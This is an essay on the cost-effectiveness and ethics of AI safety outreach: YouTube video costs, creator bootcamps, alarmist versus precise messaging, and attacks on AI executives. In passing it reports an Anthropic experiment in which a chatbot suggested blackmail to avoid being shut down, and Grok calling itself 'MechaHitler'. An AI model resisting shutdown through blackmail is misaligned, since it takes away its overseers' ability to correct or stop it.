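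AI in Context, a YouTube channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, makes fewer and more expensive videos. One dramatised the scenario *AI 2027*, and another told how Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The costs per view below are calculated from the unusually detailed figures the charity published for both videos.

| By late 2025 | *AI 2027* | MechaHitler |
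|---|---|---|
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Cost per view | about 2 cents | about 6 cents |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | about 11 cents | about 40 cents |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |

80,000 Hours thinks an hour of video could be anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth as valuable as an hour spent reading its website. At eleven cents per hour of video watched, the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between 33 cents and $33. The charity also says it has no good data on who watches or whether they do anything differently afterwards, and it isn't sure what to ask them to do.

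The most ambitious attempt to compare channels comes from Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*. They multiplied the time people spent watching each channel by three judgments of quality, then divided the result by what the channel cost:

Quality-adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

"Audience" is how influential the viewers are. "Fidelity" is how well a video conveys an important message, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. "Alignment" is how closely the message matches what the scorer wants viewers to hear. Good channels delivered about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, compared with roughly 24 for a Super Bowl advertisement, even with the advertisement's mostly American audience weighted three times as heavily.

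These figures are much less reliable than they look. One creator replied that his short videos should have scored 389 rather than 18, because the evaluators had undercounted his viewing time about tenfold and overstated his costs threefold. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the estimate, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Abramovitch stood by the costs because he had counted the creator's unpaid weeks as well as his paid ones. The creator then gave his own work a quality score at least ten times as high as the evaluators had.

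Chen also had a stake in the answer. His organisation, Manifund, funds AI safety videos, and he said at the time that it might start a fellowship for creators. Mox, a San Francisco workspace, advertised a fellowship of this kind as "attention arbitrage" in which each dollar buys about 120 minutes of viewing. Chen later helped to found Frame. He and Abramovitch published their spreadsheet and invited readers to change the weights, but they judged accuracy only by their own impression of the videos and did not ask viewers what they had understood.

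Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views, but people who saw the title and didn't click may not have realised that it referred to an experiment.

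The *AI 2027* video drew a different complaint. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it should have told viewers that the scenario depends heavily on its authors' personal judgments, and that some experts think its forecasting model would give similar results whatever data went in. The critic also thought the video implied that most experts agreed with it. A careful researcher would include these caveats, so giving the work to a respectable and careful group like 80,000 Hours doesn't guarantee that the public will hear them.

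Plz Don't Kill Us, a bootcamp in Berkeley in July 2026, gave creators far more freedom. Nearly 60 people lived there rent-free and had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, on any subject, as long as it wasn't "neglectfully misinformed" or needlessly cruel. MIRI paid for part of the bootcamp. One organiser hoped it would get more views per dollar than advertising, according to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*.

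One of its biggest successes was a TikTok in which Avisha NessAiver, a science communicator, debunked false claims about data centres' water use. The video got more than 6 million views and 800,000 likes, while Andy Masley's long essay on the same subject got 452 likes. NessAiver then posted a second video with more nuance. If his figures were as sound as Masley's, this is the best argument for dividing the work, because a simple message gave accurate information to people who would never have read the essay.

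But the freedom didn't produce much variety of opinion. The organisers told fellows they needn't mention AI at all, and one said he would encourage them to argue against extinction risk if they wanted to. The journalist covering the bootcamp watched hundreds of its videos and never saw one that argued against it. That may be because the fellows heard good arguments, or because they wanted to please hosts they admired, a danger the same organiser had noticed.

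The bootcamp also shows how hard it is to keep reputations separate. MIRI tries to hire writers who stick to valid arguments, but the article that mentions MIRI's funding also describes people volunteering to be waterboarded at a party at the venue. The organisers said they only learned of this afterwards. The incident has no bearing on whether superintelligence is dangerous, but a reader who had never heard of MIRI would have first seen its name alongside the waterboarding story.

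Paying a creator who disagrees with the sponsor might preserve more independence. ControlAI sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science show SciShow that got 1.8 million views. Green told the Washington Post in a statement that he leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the other views seriously. If his viewers know who paid for the episode, they can trust that he isn't just repeating the sponsor's views.

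### Alarm first, nuance later?

The forum commenter with nine long emails argued that the whole movement, not just some groups, should have worked in two stages. When *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, everyone should have joined in saying that we would probably all die and that stopping AI was the most urgent task in the world. Once respectable people were discussing a pause, the movement could have started to hedge. Instead, the commenter complained, its members "killed all the momentum" by being precise.

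The proposal is partly sensible, because people have to care about a subject before they will listen to its complications, and nobody explains a fire's chemistry before shouting "fire". But it would also require someone who agrees with Hubinger that the risk is a little above 10% to announce that death is likely, which is false by their own estimate. The commenter accepts that engaging messages exaggerate, and offers as a model Donald Trump's claim that Canada has been "ripping us off for decades", though the commenter also calls Trump a liar.

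The second stage also works only if the audience is still paying attention. The average viewer of the *AI 2027* video stopped watching before a third of it was over, so a caveat near the end would have missed most viewers. A correction a year later will reach even fewer of them, but it will reach the movement's opponents, who can present it as a retreat.

It is also unclear whether precision caused the book to lose attention. Books usually get most of their attention in the first few weeks, whatever their supporters say about them. And Hubinger's post reached a huge audience a year later with its caveats intact. Even allowing for an exceptional week, that is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public must hear an exaggeration first.

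A two-stage message can work even when the first stage is true. NessAiver's pair of videos fits that pattern if the first was accurate, as does Schneider's advice to publish at several lengths. For example, someone could say in September, "Companies are building something they may not be able to control," and explain in October how likely that is. Listeners who missed the October explanation would still have heard something true.

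A bigger problem with alarming people and stopping there may be that it doesn't lead to action. Another commenter pointed out that AI in Context mostly turns its viewers into newsletter subscribers, while Plz Don't Kill Us counted views, and neither was designed to end with a political request. A YouTuber who makes long videos about AI decided against short ones because he thinks their makers can't get viewers even to join a chat server, let alone a protest.

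### Responsibility for extreme reactions

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a document in his backpack listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about extinction risk from AI, and a Substack account in his name had posted about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Transformer, he had sent 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years.

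PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". It had made a similar statement in late 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist in a different group, Stop AI. Stop AI also condemned violence. But Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the April attack on the incendiary rhetoric of "doomers" in general, which shows how these groups share a reputation. There is no obvious sign that the public agreed with him, since most Americans still thought AI was moving too fast that autumn.

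The suspect's posts show that he knew the movement's arguments, but not that the arguments made him violent. The book was a bestseller, and nearly all its readers have harmed nobody. Police also arrested two people for shooting at Altman's house within 48 hours of the first attack, then released them pending investigation. The two reportedly had no connection with the first suspect. Executives can also be attacked in industries that nobody has called a threat to human survival. In December 2024 a gunman killed the head of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare.

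Frightening language could still be harmful even though few people react violently to it. If a warning reached ten million people and led just one of them to carry out an attack, no experiment could detect an effect that rare.

The best case against a strong link is Transformer's point that decades of warnings about climate catastrophe haven't led to the attacks on oil executives one might have expected. This is real evidence that talk of catastrophe doesn't reliably make people violent, but the comparison is imperfect. Climate change has millions of contributors and builds up slowly, while warnings about AI often concern a few well-known people and a deadline only years away. The article also argues that organised politics gives angry people something better to do. That is plausible, but the suspect had already found an organised group that forbids its members to break the law.

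These uncertainties are another reason to be careful with numbers. Someone wondering whether desperate measures are justified will weigh them against the danger he has heard described. If a campaigner who believes the risk is 10% tells him that everyone will certainly die, he will weigh them against a risk ten times higher than the one the campaigner believes in.

Describing a danger is also different from recommending an attack, which John Sherman did, at least in words. The Center for AI Safety hired him as its director of public engagement, then parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of a podcast in which he had said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to walk to the laboratories and "burn them down". The Center said that statements like this didn't reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people who discovered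 the risk would reasonably want to shut the work down, which he could have said just as briefly.
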